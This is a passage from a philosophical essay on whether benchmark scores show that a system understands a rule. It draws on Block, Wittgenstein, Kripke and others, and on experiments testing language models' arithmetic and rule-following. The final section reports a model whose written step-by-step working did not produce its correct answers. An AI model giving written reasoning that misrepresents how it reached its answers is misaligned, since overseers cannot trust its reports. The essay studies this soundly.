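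Searle's argument applies to every program, however well it performs. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he denies that anything understands merely because it runs the right program. If he is right, neither the restaurant system's score of 970 nor a perfect oral exam would establish understanding, so his argument gives no reason to prefer one test to another. Behaviour is still some evidence on his view. He says it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would stop attributing them if he learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour.

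### Block's lookup machine

Block thinks that some machines that manipulate symbols could be intelligent, so his objection doesn't depend on a view about all programs. It rests on his description of one machine that clearly isn't intelligent. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, but his argument also applies to understanding.

He begins with every conversation that two people could type in an hour, taking turns. There are enormously many, but the number is finite because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly and records them on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations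 that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and it can continue this way for the full hour.

The machine responds sensibly to whatever anyone types, including things nobody will ever type. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are not evidence of his intelligence. Block would call the machine equally unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because it only searches a list.

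The objection threatens the second premise. If Block is right, it matters how a system produces its answers, at least in that some mechanisms rule out intelligence. He calls this view psychologism. It doesn't require every intelligent being to work the way humans do, so he can still call his Martians intelligent.

Turing had considered something similar on a small scale. He thought Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" covered devices such as a machine with a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and he expected a sustained oral exam to distinguish such a machine from a real poet. Block's machine is also a contrivance, but it would pass the exam because its tapes include every such exam.

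Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. He compares the machine to a man wooing a woman with lines of poetry that someone else is whispering to him. This may preserve the idea that understanding is a matter of behaviour. But if reciting someone else's answer and giving one's own are different behaviours even when the words are identical, a test that scores only the words can't distinguish them.

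### How large the table would be

A simpler version of the machine could judge visits to the restaurant. If each description is 20 words long and uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible descriptions. That is roughly the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a table with an entry for each description could not exist.

Most of those strings are gibberish. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 such sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. Block notes that the machine could save space by storing a tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. The tree would then branch only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, which still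 gives 10^750 branches.

A table for a narrow task could be much smaller. If every visit could be described in one meaningful 20-word sentence, the table would need 10^15 entries by Block's figure. Each sentence and its verdict would take about 33 bytes, or 33 petabytes in all, which a large data centre could hold. Filling in the verdicts would be harder, since one person judging a visit every second would need about 32 million years. With two-sentence descriptions, the table would need 10^30 entries and would again be too large to store.

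Block thinks the full machine counts against the performance-based account even though nobody could build it. The account is a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible case of sensible answers without intelligence is enough to refute such a claim, even if the laws of physics forbid it. He adds that physics may not forbid it, since the tapes might fit inside a head if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible.

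Dennett suggested a different defence when he responded to an early version of the paper. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. The account could therefore require a system to avoid such an explosion as well as give sensible answers. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify.

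Block's argument refutes the claim that understanding is nothing more than giving the right answers, provided one shares his judgment about the machine, as most readers probably will. It is much weaker against the claim that right answers are good evidence of understanding. Nobody can build the full table, so an examiner who gets sensible answers to a wide range of questions can be confident that she isn't talking to a machine that uses one. Block suggests a more practical worry, a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with a set of tricks. He has in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, which Weizenbaum's secretary asked to talk to in private. It picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them.

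### What new cases rule out

A held-out test is good for detecting a much smaller table, one that contains only the training visits. This table has no entry for a new visit, so the system must guess or give a fixed answer. If half the test visits break the rule, guessing gets about 500 out of 1,000 right, and the chance of reaching 970 by luck is negligible. But if dogs are so rare that only 30 visits break the rule, a table that answers "not broken" whenever it finds no match also scores 970. The test therefore rules out the small table only when the system scores far above what the fallback answer would get and there is no contamination.

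A slightly better table is harder to detect. When it finds no exact match, it could copy the verdict on the most similar stored visit. It would then always give an answer, and the answer would be right wherever similar visits deserve the same verdict, as visits with different terriers usually do. It might give the wrong verdict if the description mentions a hot dog, depending on how it measures similarity.

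No held-out test can detect Block's full table, because the table already has entries for the new visits, but the table's size rules it out. A system made of a trillion 16-bit numbers can store at most 1.6 × 10^13 separate yes-or-no verdicts, less than 2% of the 10^15 single-sentence visits. If it is right about nearly all of those visits, it must be using some pattern in the verdicts.

Neither argument shows that the system is using the right pattern. The program that searches for the word "dog" is tiny, applies to every description anyone could write, and has stored no visits. It is a general policy that gives right answers for the wrong reason. The performance-based account can explain what is wrong with it, because the program's mistake about the hot dog shows that the third premise is false. But on this account, nothing is wrong with a policy whose verdicts and explanations never fail,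 however odd its mechanism. Readers who want the system to follow the rule, and not merely accord with it, will find that too generous, as will those who side with Wittgenstein in tying understanding to a shared practice.

Even by this generous standard, the score of 970 supports only part of the third premise. It is evidence that the system can apply the rule, but the strength of that evidence depends on how varied the visits were. If the rule covers twenty kinds of visit and the system always misjudges one kind, a test with one visit of each kind would reveal the failure, while a thousand visits of the other nineteen kinds would not. The smaller test would be a better check of whether the system can apply the rule across its range, although it would give a less reliable estimate of how often the system errs with real guests.

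Neither test requires an explanation. People who can explain a rule can usually apply it, and vice versa, so an owner who hears a trainee explain the notice well can expect him to apply it well. Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models can explain a concept correctly and then misapply it, so the two abilities need to be tested separately in models.

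## Understanding as correct use in a shared practice

An examiner needs an answer key to test anyone's abilities. On a performance-based account of understanding, she can use the restaurant owner's key. A use-based account must first explain what makes the answers in that key right, including answers about visits that nobody has imagined yet.

Most versions of this account go back to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein wrote that for a large class of cases, though not for all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Someone who wants to know what "dogs" means on the notice should therefore look at how people apply the word, how they teach it to children and how they settle arguments about it. Knowing what the owner pictured wouldn't help, since he might picture a spaniel and still mean greyhounds too.

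### The pupil who writes 1004

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil does well on exercises and tests in series such as 0, 2, 4, 6, up to 1000. His teacher then tells him to continue "+2" beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the earlier examples doesn't help, because he got those right. Perhaps he naturally takes the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on. He would have scored full marks on a held-out test of numbers below 1000.

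The teacher will say that she meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein doesn't deny this, but he asks what it means. She wasn't thinking about 1002 when she gave the order, or about writing 100,036 after 100,034. Her claim means roughly that she would have said 1002 if anybody had asked her. Similarly, the restaurant owner never thought about a Chihuahua in a handbag, but he would have turned it away without hesitation.

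She could try a better explanation, such as "write the next number but one, every time". But the pupil might understand "every time" in his own way too. If people always needed an interpretation to apply a rule, they would need a second interpretation to apply the first. Any action would accord with the rule on some interpretation and conflict with it on another, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. Wittgenstein concludes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp when they follow the rule or go against it in actual cases.

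Wittgenstein uses a signpost as an example. A walker usually turns left at the signpost because she has learned to react to it that way, not because she interprets it. Wittgenstein adds that this only explains what causes her to turn. She goes by the signpost only in so far as there is a custom of using signposts, and he says that following a rule is likewise a practice. In his view, there could not have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. He also holds that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. Otherwise, 1004 would have been correct because the pupil sincerely believed he was adding 2.

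Teachers bring learners into a practice partly by correcting them. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who continues a pattern, then lets the pupil continue it and responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. He distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them. Correction also helps outsiders see what the rules are. Someone watching an unfamiliar game can sometimes tell a mistake from a correct move by how the players behave, just as we can often recognise that someone is correcting a slip of the tongue in a language we don't know.

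There is no particular number of correct answers that a pupil must give before the teacher can say that he understands. Vinten (2013) explains in a set of reading notes that, for Wittgenstein, correct application is still a criterion of understanding, even though we can imagine someone going on differently. Wittgenstein was replying to the view that understanding must be a state behind the answers that produces the correct ones, a view that the lack of a fixed number can encourage. The restaurant system's 970 correct answers therefore count for something on this account too, but Wittgenstein thought that how much such evidence counts depends on the circumstances. A pupil who thinks of the right formula and says "Now I know how to go on" is using those words correctly if, for example, he has learned algebra and used such formulas before.

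### Reasons or regularities

Wittgenstein also wrote that he follows a rule "blindly", which seems to make people more like machines. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, responds with the example of someone who is asked why he wrote 1002 after 1000. He can answer that he is adding 2 and the rule requires 1002. If asked why the rule requires that, he can say that it is doing the same thing as before. If asked why that is the same thing, he can only say that it just is. He still had a reason for writing 1002, even though he has no further reason to give.

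A parrot or a machine might produce 998, 1000, 1002 without any such reason. Child says it has no sense that writing 1004 after 1000 would be wrong and no idea that there are such things as rules, so it conforms to "add 2" without following it. But someone can follow a rule without being able to state it. Child once read the phrase "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, though he only later worked out that "cometh" is singular. A chess player may be unable to recite the rules, but she must be able to tell an opponent that he can't move a bishop like that.

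Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, whom Child is answering, think the later Wittgenstein saw only an analogy between meaning and rules. They doubt that anyone can explain how following a linguistic rule differs from merely acting in accordance with it. Child accepts that he can't explain the difference without using the notion of a rule, but he sees nothing wrong with that. Whether ordinary speech follows rules matters little for the restaurant, because the owner's notice is a rule on anybody's view.

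The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tried to explain how a learner enters a practice. If children had to know the rules of a language before they could speak it, they would need another language to state those rules in, and so on. According to *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026), Sellars avoided this regress with the idea of pattern-governed behaviour. Adults who have mastered the language reward some of a child's responses and discourage others, until the child's behaviour fits the pattern. Only later can the child state the rules and criticise other people for breaking them.

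For Sellars, much of that pattern consists of inferences. Some are formal, such as concluding "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Others, which Sellars called material inferences, depend on what the words mean, such as concluding "the streets are wet" from "it has been raining". A waiter who understands "dog" will infer from "she has a terrier" that she has a dog and will need to leave it outside. Using language also requires links with the world. Someone who sees a terrier and says "dog" makes what Sellars called a language-entry transition, and someone who hears "mind the dog" and steps aside makes a language-exit transition.

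Robert Brandom developed this view into a theory of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which someone who makes a claim takes on commitments. A waiter who tells Derek that he has broken the rule owes him a reason if he asks for one. The waiter must also accept what follows from his claim, such as that the next guest with a guide dog has broken the rule too. As Janović and Babič put it, the rules in Brandom's version are norms from the start, since they concern how speakers ought to use words.

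Paul Horwich disagrees. He thinks that regularities of use are enough to give a word its meaning, and that we can describe them without mentioning norms. For example, people regularly accept certain sentences containing "red" in certain circumstances, such as when a red surface is in view. An idealised law describes this tendency, much as the gas laws describe the combined effect of many molecules, and it allows for occasional mistakes. Someone understands the word if her use of it results from the same regularity as the community's, and she doesn't need any particular inner state. People feel that they ought to use the word as others do, but Horwich explains this by the benefits of doing so, such as being able to communicate.

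A held-out score is far better evidence of understanding on Horwich's account than on Brandom's. If the verdicts in the answer key reflect how people generally use "dog", a system that agrees with 97% of them has come close to the communal use. But Horwich also requires the system's answers to result from the right regularity, so agreement on the tested visits isn't quite enough. The program that searches for the word "dog" can match the owner's verdicts, but its answers result from a different regularity.

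### Kripke's sceptic

All these philosophers assume that some fact about a speaker or a community settles which rule she is following. Kripke's 1982 book challenges that assumption. In the book, a sceptic questions Kripke's own past use of "plus", but the argument works for anyone. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57 and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. (Everyone has a largest number they have dealt with, and 57 keeps the example small.) The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant the quaddition function, or "quus" for short:

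x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Since 68 quus 57 is 5, the sceptic says, she should answer "5" if she wants to use "plus" as she always has.

Kripke calls this suggestion wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic challenges her to produce that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that the sceptic grants her perfect memory and complete access to her own mind and behaviour. So if she still can't find the fact, it can't be because she hasn't looked hard enough.

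Her past answers fit both addition and quaddition. More practice wouldn't rule out quaddition, because the sceptic could redefine it to differ from addition only for numbers larger than any she has added.

She might say that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of sums. Suppose she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting". She may have meant something that matches ordinary counting except when one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "counting" with a further instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that too.

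Her disposition to answer "125" is a more promising candidate. She had it before anyone asked, and she has similar dispositions for many sums she has never done. The sceptic makes three objections. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can let quaddition differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith, who always forgets to carry, answers "28" to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake. Third, a disposition concerns what she would say, but the meaning of "plus" determines what she should say.

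The second objection is also a problem for performance-based accounts, since they define understanding by abilities. Suppose a system lets in every guide dog, although the owner means his rule literally. The system could be misapplying his rule, or correctly applying a different rule that exempts working dogs. Its dispositions are the same in either case. We call its verdicts mistakes because the owner asked it to apply his rule, which is a fact about its situation rather than its abilities.

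Addition may be a better hypothesis than quaddition about what a person means by "plus" because it is simpler, but people know what they mean without inferring it from their past sums. David Lewis proposed instead that simplicity helps determine what a person means, whether or not she considers it. On this view, quaddition is a less natural thing to mean because it requires doing different things in different cases. Boghossian doubts that Lewis's notion of naturalness for physical properties can also cover mathematical functions.

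Kripke also considers whether a person who adds is like a machine built to add. As Wittgenstein pointed out, a real machine's parts can bend or melt, and then it produces something other than the sum. To call this a breakdown, we need to know what the machine was supposed to do. Its designer could tell us, but the sceptic would ask what made it true that the designer meant addition. A learned system may not even have a designer who wrote the rule into it.

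As a last resort, Kripke considers the reply that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which can't be explained in other terms. He calls this reply desperate and says it leaves the state completely mysterious. Several later philosophers have been more willing to accept it. Colin McGinn objects that the sceptic simply assumes that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind, and Boghossian thinks Kripke needed to show that there was something wrong with irreducible facts about what people think.

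### Replies on behalf of dispositions

Simon Blackburn answers the first objection by comparing a person's dispositions to the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. He thinks a person's dispositions can likewise extend to sums she will never reach. Boghossian replies that the glass could be there without changing, but the person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

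Jared Warren tries to deal with mistakes by counting only what she would say in normal conditions, when she is not, for example, drunk or exhausted, and by requiring her to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. This excludes careless errors, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it doesn't exclude a woman who means some other function and regularly makes the mistake of giving the sum. Warren could exclude her by adding that in normal conditions she means addition, but then he would be assuming what he set out to explain.

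I think these arguments are a problem for the dispositional view as a complete theory of meaning. They are much less of a problem for the everyday practice of judging what someone means from what she is disposed to say, because that practice doesn't need to rule out every logically possible alternative.

### Kripke's communal solution

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded, but he doesn't accept that nobody means anything. He instead explains when people may say that someone means addition by "plus". They may say it of Jones if he agrees with them in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers are not usually bizarre. An answer of "126" to 68 + 57 looks like a slip in a familiar procedure, while "5" would be bizarre. Talking about Jones in this way is useful because people rely on each other's answers.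 A customer who wants five apples, for example, needs to know whether the grocer is likely to count the way she does.

The solution makes a speaker's membership of a community essential, but it has a serious problem. When people say that Jones means addition, they are following a rule about when to say so. If no fact determines which rule anybody is following, no fact determines whether they are following that one correctly. Boghossian and others have argued that any account that denies that there are such facts has this problem.

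In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker raised another objection, denying that Wittgenstein held any such scepticism. The *Philosophical Investigations* supports them. In the section where Wittgenstein states the paradox, that any course of action can be made to accord with a rule, he goes on to say that it rests on the mistaken assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. Baker and Hacker held that someone who knows what a rule is already knows what would accord with it, so a community's agreement isn't needed to connect the rule to its applications. Kripke had partly anticipated this objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented the argument as it had struck him and said that Wittgenstein would probably not have approved of many of his formulations.

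If Baker and Hacker are right about Wittgenstein, the use-based account doesn't need Kripke's solution. John McDowell, who also thinks that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, still gives training and custom a central place. On this reading, the community teaches people to add 2, and someone who has learned this can see that 1002 comes next. The community's agreement on 1002 isn't what makes it correct.

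### Kripke's argument against test scores

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. They regard a language model as a working version of the idea that meaning is use, because it learns from the contexts in which words occur. Its training data correspond to the woman's past sums, and held-out cases from the same distribution are like more sums below 57. A test with out-of-distribution cases goes beyond that range, but it is still finite, so it only makes the record longer.

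The argument also applies to the restaurant. If no dog in the training data or the tests weighed more than 80 kilograms, a perfect score would fit both "no dogs" and "no dogs up to 80 kilograms". Adding a 90-kilogram mastiff to the test would exclude the second rule, but not "no dogs up to 90 kilograms". Barman and colleagues conclude that neither held-out accuracy nor success on selected out-of-distribution cases is sufficient evidence that a model has acquired a rule.

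Barman and colleagues consider the reply that training gives a model something like a disposition, since the model assigns probabilities to words in contexts that were not in its training data. They answer that this helps only if the new contexts follow the same statistical patterns as the old ones, which is what the sceptic questions. Another reply is that developers could build in a preference for certain rules. Barman and colleagues accept that a model can be programmed with particular procedures, but say this doesn't give it a general ability to follow rules or show that it can learn new ones.

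They propose testing a system's capacity for abstraction, which means replacing particular values with variables to get a general function, and recursion, which means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results. The ten models they tested gave correct answers more often than they applied the rules correctly.

The argument may prove too much, because people also learn from a finite number of examples, and a child's arithmetic exam contains only so many sums. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a teacher of a university course on the philosophy of AI, observes that the sceptical problem arises for people and language models alike. Schools still give exams, and chip makers still test their chips. These tests can't refute the sceptic, but they provide what the post calls an "operational guarantee", which is usually all that anyone wants. For example, a nine-year-old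 who can multiply four-digit numbers passes without having to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one.

Barman and colleagues do distinguish a human speaker, whom a community goes on correcting, from a model taking a test, which is only scored against a benchmark, a "frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This is a good point about what keeps a speaker to a rule, but it is less helpful for deciding whether she has learned it. As they admit, the practice settles which answers are correct without revealing what capacity produces them. Kripke's problem also applies to their own tests, since a model that applied an addition procedure perfectly to numbers of up to 35 digits might still fail at 36.

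I think the main weakness is the shift from one question to another. Kripke's sceptic grants the woman all the evidence she could want and asks what makes it true that she means addition. An owner deciding whether to trust a score of 970 is asking how good his evidence is. A finite record may be good evidence of a rule even if no finite record can determine one, just as a finite number of measurements can be good evidence for a law of physics. Barman and colleagues distinguish Kripke's argument from general scepticism about predicting new cases from old ones, but their advice about test scores depends on how well scores predict new cases.

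A more modest argument still holds. Barman and colleagues cite experiments in which small models did well on familiar and slightly unfamiliar cases, then failed abruptly on cases further away. They would expect a system that had learned the rule to keep applying it correctly, or to get gradually worse as it reached limits such as memory. If models often fail abruptly, a good score near the training data is weak evidence about cases far from it, which is a reason to test models further from familiar cases than we test children. However, this argument depends on how models behave, not on quaddition.

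### Three systems at the restaurant door

The two accounts lead to different verdicts on systems that respond differently to correction. Suppose the owner relies on his wording and tests three such systems.

The first system is a sealed box. It judges every visit correctly and answers any question about the rule, but nothing people tell it changes what it does. The second system gets 150 visits in 1,000 wrong. When a waiter explains that a guide dog is still a dog, it withdraws its verdict and judges the next guide dog correctly, and it can point to the notice when a guest asks why. The third system is a language model that judges 970 visits in 1,000 correctly and was trained partly on people's corrections.

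| System | Performance-based account | Use-based account, in Brandom's version | Use-based account, in Horwich's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed box | Understands the rule | Only accords with it | Probably understands it |
| Correctable system | Understands it imperfectly, because it isn't reliable | Understands it as a learner does | Understands it imperfectly, because its use differs from other people's |
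| Language model | Depends on what it can do now | Depends on whether it takes part in the practice | Mostly understands it, if the right regularity explains its answers |

The sealed box differs from a waiter who is always right but never listens to anyone, because the waiter learned the rule from people who corrected him and could listen if he chose to. Still, nobody would say that the waiter didn't understand the notice, so it may seem perverse to deny that the box does. The difference doesn't affect the box's verdicts while the practice stays the same. But if a guest complains, and the owner and his staff agree that from now on guide dogs don't count, the box will go on turning them away and nobody can correct it. (If its verdicts did keep up with the change, it would be hard to say in what sense nobody could correct it.) Someone who holds a performance-based account can reply that the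 box understood the old rule perfectly and that the owner has now replaced it. That seems right if he puts up a new notice, but it is less clear if he keeps the old one and says that this is how everyone should have read it.

The second system raises the opposite problem, since an account that values correction might seem to excuse any number of mistakes. Wittgenstein sets a limit by imagining explorers who hear people speaking but find no regular connection between their sounds and their actions. He says this is too irregular to call a language. Similarly, a system that judged visits at random would not be following the notice, even if it apologised after each mistake. The system also shouldn't accept every correction. If it agreed with a guest who said that poodles aren't dogs, it would be deferring to the guest instead of following the rule. A participant in the practice has to be able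 to tell good corrections from bad ones and sometimes argue back.

The use-based account therefore requires testing how the system responds to correction, which held-out accuracy does not measure. An examiner could correct the system, check whether it applied the correction to new visits, and then give it a false correction to see whether it objected. Someone who holds a performance-based account could also count these abilities as part of understanding, since they are ways of doing related things with the rule. Supporters of the two accounts would then recommend similar tests but still disagree about why the results matter.

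### Does a language model take part in a practice?

The third system is the hardest to classify. One reason to count it as a participant is that its training resembles the process Sellars described. Janović and Babič think a chatbot's behaviour is so plainly pattern-governed that the claim hardly needs a philosophical argument. The model first learns to predict words in a huge body of text, and people then reward some of its answers over others. After this training, it makes material inferences and gives and justifies reasons much as people do, though nobody has provided it with explicit rules of reasoning. It also uses most words very nearly as the community does, which is a large part of what Horwich requires.

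People also, to some extent, treat models as participants. They ask a model why it reached a verdict, tell it when they think it is wrong, and repeat its better arguments to others. If language is a game of giving and asking for reasons, a model that does both in a long conversation about Derek's dog is at least making moves in it.

Janović and Babič, however, point out that a community introduces a child to a limited selection of words and connects some of them with things the child can see. A model gets an enormous, largely unselected amount of text, and a learning algorithm does most of what parents and teachers do for a child. The chatbots they discuss also lack senses and limbs, so they have no language-entry or language-exit transitions. This last objection has less force against a system that judges visits through a camera and locks the door.

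Janović and Babič also say that a chatbot revises an answer only when someone prompts it to. Horwich once suggested that following a rule, even implicitly, involves correcting one's first inclinations, though he later doubted that this was necessary. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer sometimes change a step without being asked. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* warns against reading too much into this written reasoning, because it is more output from the model and may not reveal how the model reached its answer. Corrections also may not last. If the model's parameters stay fixed after training, a waiter's remark about guide dogs can affect its answers for the rest of a conversation but not in the next one, unless the system has a way to store the remark.

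The most basic objection is that a system could predict how people apply a rule without using it as a rule itself. Wittgenstein contrasted a statute book with a work of anthropology that describes how people deal with thieves. Child explains that a judge uses the statute as a rule, not as a record of what people tend to do. Judges also give reasons for their decisions. A model trained to predict what people write might be closer to someone who reads the anthropology and announces what the owner would probably say about Derek. Her predictions could be perfect even if she thought of the notice only as a fact about the owner. However, a system may begin by predicting and end up doing more, as Sellars thought children do when they move from fitting a pattern to criticising people who break it.

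Training on human corrections doesn't by itself settle whether a model understands a rule. When Wittgenstein said that training causes a walker to react to a signpost, he added that this doesn't explain what going by the signpost consists in. Likewise, a model that has been corrected many times may still only accord with the rule. Better evidence is whether the model, when challenged, withdraws a bad verdict, defends a good one, and applies the point to a guest with a ferret. Brandom might be satisfied with a model that did all this reliably, but Child would still want to know whether it gave its answers because the rule required them.

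## Tests that vary the case, the range and the question

The notice on the restaurant door applies equally to a couple and to a coach party of sixty, but the larger party has more guests to check. An examiner may therefore learn more about the restaurant system by testing it on larger parties than by adding another thousand visits of the usual size. She can also ask the system to state the rule, or replace the rule with an unfamiliar one. Researchers have tried all three approaches on language models.

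### Longer numbers, same rule

Addition suits this kind of test because the same procedure works for numbers of any length and nobody disputes the answers. Barman and colleagues trained several language models on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. For one model, Lucie-7B, held-out accuracy did not predict accuracy on longer numbers. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, it got 98.6% of held-out sums in that range right, but only 13.6% of sums with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% with 33 or 34.

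Longer sums test two abilities at once, as Barman and colleagues point out: applying the procedure and representing a longer number. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model hasn't learned the general rule, even though a person who can add two 30-digit numbers on paper would hardly notice a 31st digit. Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on numbers of up to 20 digits, and then helped it by marking the column that each digit belonged to. Its accuracy on sums with 23 or 24 digits rose from 0% to 34.2%. The markers show which digits line up but not how to carry, so some of the failure probably came from losing track of the columns.

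Checking a coach party for dogs is more like another of Barman and colleagues' tests, in which a model has to determine whether every number in a list is positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and change the answer on reaching a counterexample. The instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The model had the rule but could not apply it reliably to that many items.

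Their main experiment tested whether models could put a rule into general form and then use it. It used 214 pairs of problems based on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model receives the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for these quantities and has to write a formula for her earnings, here (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The second problem has the same structure in a different setting, a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. In a separate request, the model gets the new numbers and its own formula, even if that formula is wrong, and has to calculate the answer, which should be $3,485.

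The models also solved the second problem directly, without a formula. Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% on this test and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2%, so judged by these scores alone, they are about equally good. When they used their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. The smaller model could directly solve many problems that it couldn't solve with its formula. It resembles Ryle's villagers without a map, and philosophers who disagree about the villagers will also disagree about the model.

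Barman and colleagues then raised the largest number in each second problem to 13 digits. The scores through the formula fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, and OLMo-2-32B got nothing right. The formulas were about as good as before, since the first problem in each pair hadn't changed. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition. It got the right answer from 181 of them with the original numbers, but from only 90 with the large ones.

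This result probably reflects difficulty with long multiplication rather than a failure to grasp what a formula is for. In a control experiment, Qwen3-32B received the same large numbers, already matched to their letters, and solved the problem without its formula. It scored 45.3%, so using the formula made almost no difference. Barman and colleagues had switched off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it works at length before answering, limited how much it could write, and accepted only exact answers. Few people could multiply 13-digit numbers under such conditions, and their errors would not show that they misunderstood the formula.

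On a performance-based account, a system has an ability if it would succeed reliably in suitable conditions, so a test's result depends on whether its conditions were suitable. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B explicit procedures with one to five operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring. The model got 99.6% of the single operations right. On whole procedures, it scored 27.5% when it had to give only the final result and 97.2% when it also wrote down the intermediate results. An examiner who used only the first format would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

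These tests don't show where the leading systems of late 2026 would fail, because the models were small or a year or two old, and the Qwen3 models in the word-problem test worked without an aid that they normally have. But the method can still be used on newer systems. If a system's accuracy collapses as the cases grow, the examiner can help with one part of the task at a time, such as lining up the columns, and see which help restores the accuracy. The restaurant owner could give his system a numbered list of the sixty guests. If it then found the terrier, it had been having trouble keeping track of the guests rather than understanding the notice.

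### Right answers from wrong steps

Examiners often ask candidates to show their working, because a right answer may come from a bad method or a lucky guess. Barman and colleagues did this with addition, giving each model a version of the method that children learn at school and asking it to record every step. To add 95 and 17, the model adds the last digits, 5 and 7, to get 12, then writes 2 and carries 1. Next it adds 9, 1 and the carried 1 to get 11, writes 1 in front of the 2, and carries 1 again. With no digits left, it writes the carried 1 at the front to get 112.

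Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums of five-digit numbers right. Barman and colleagues say in their main text that the model executed the rule correctly in only 24 of these. An appendix reports that even lenient scoring found no correct executions, and they don't reconcile the two figures. On either count, most of the correct answers did not come from the steps the model wrote down. For example, when asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, which led to 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

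This was typical. Over 1,000 sums of different lengths, the model gave 594 correct answers, and only 28 of them matched the result of its own final step. It removed the last digits correctly almost every time, but it got the carried digit right in only 49.4% of steps, about the same as if it had always written the same digit.

The model's answers matched the rule, but it wasn't following the procedure it had been given. That doesn't mean it couldn't add. A pupil who is told to use a new method of adding may do the sum the way she already knows and fill in the boxes with nonsense to satisfy the teacher. The model presumably had some other method too, though a limited one, since only 39% of its answers were correct with 35-digit numbers. Oddly, writing the useless record seems to have helped, because the model got only 26% right when asked for the sum alone and 14% when asked to work step by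 step in its own way.

Written steps are therefore poor evidence of what guides a system unless its answer depends on them. An examiner can check this by comparing the answer with what the steps imply. If the restaurant system writes "the guest has a cat, and the notice bans only dogs" and then answers "broken", its explanation can't be the reason for its answer.

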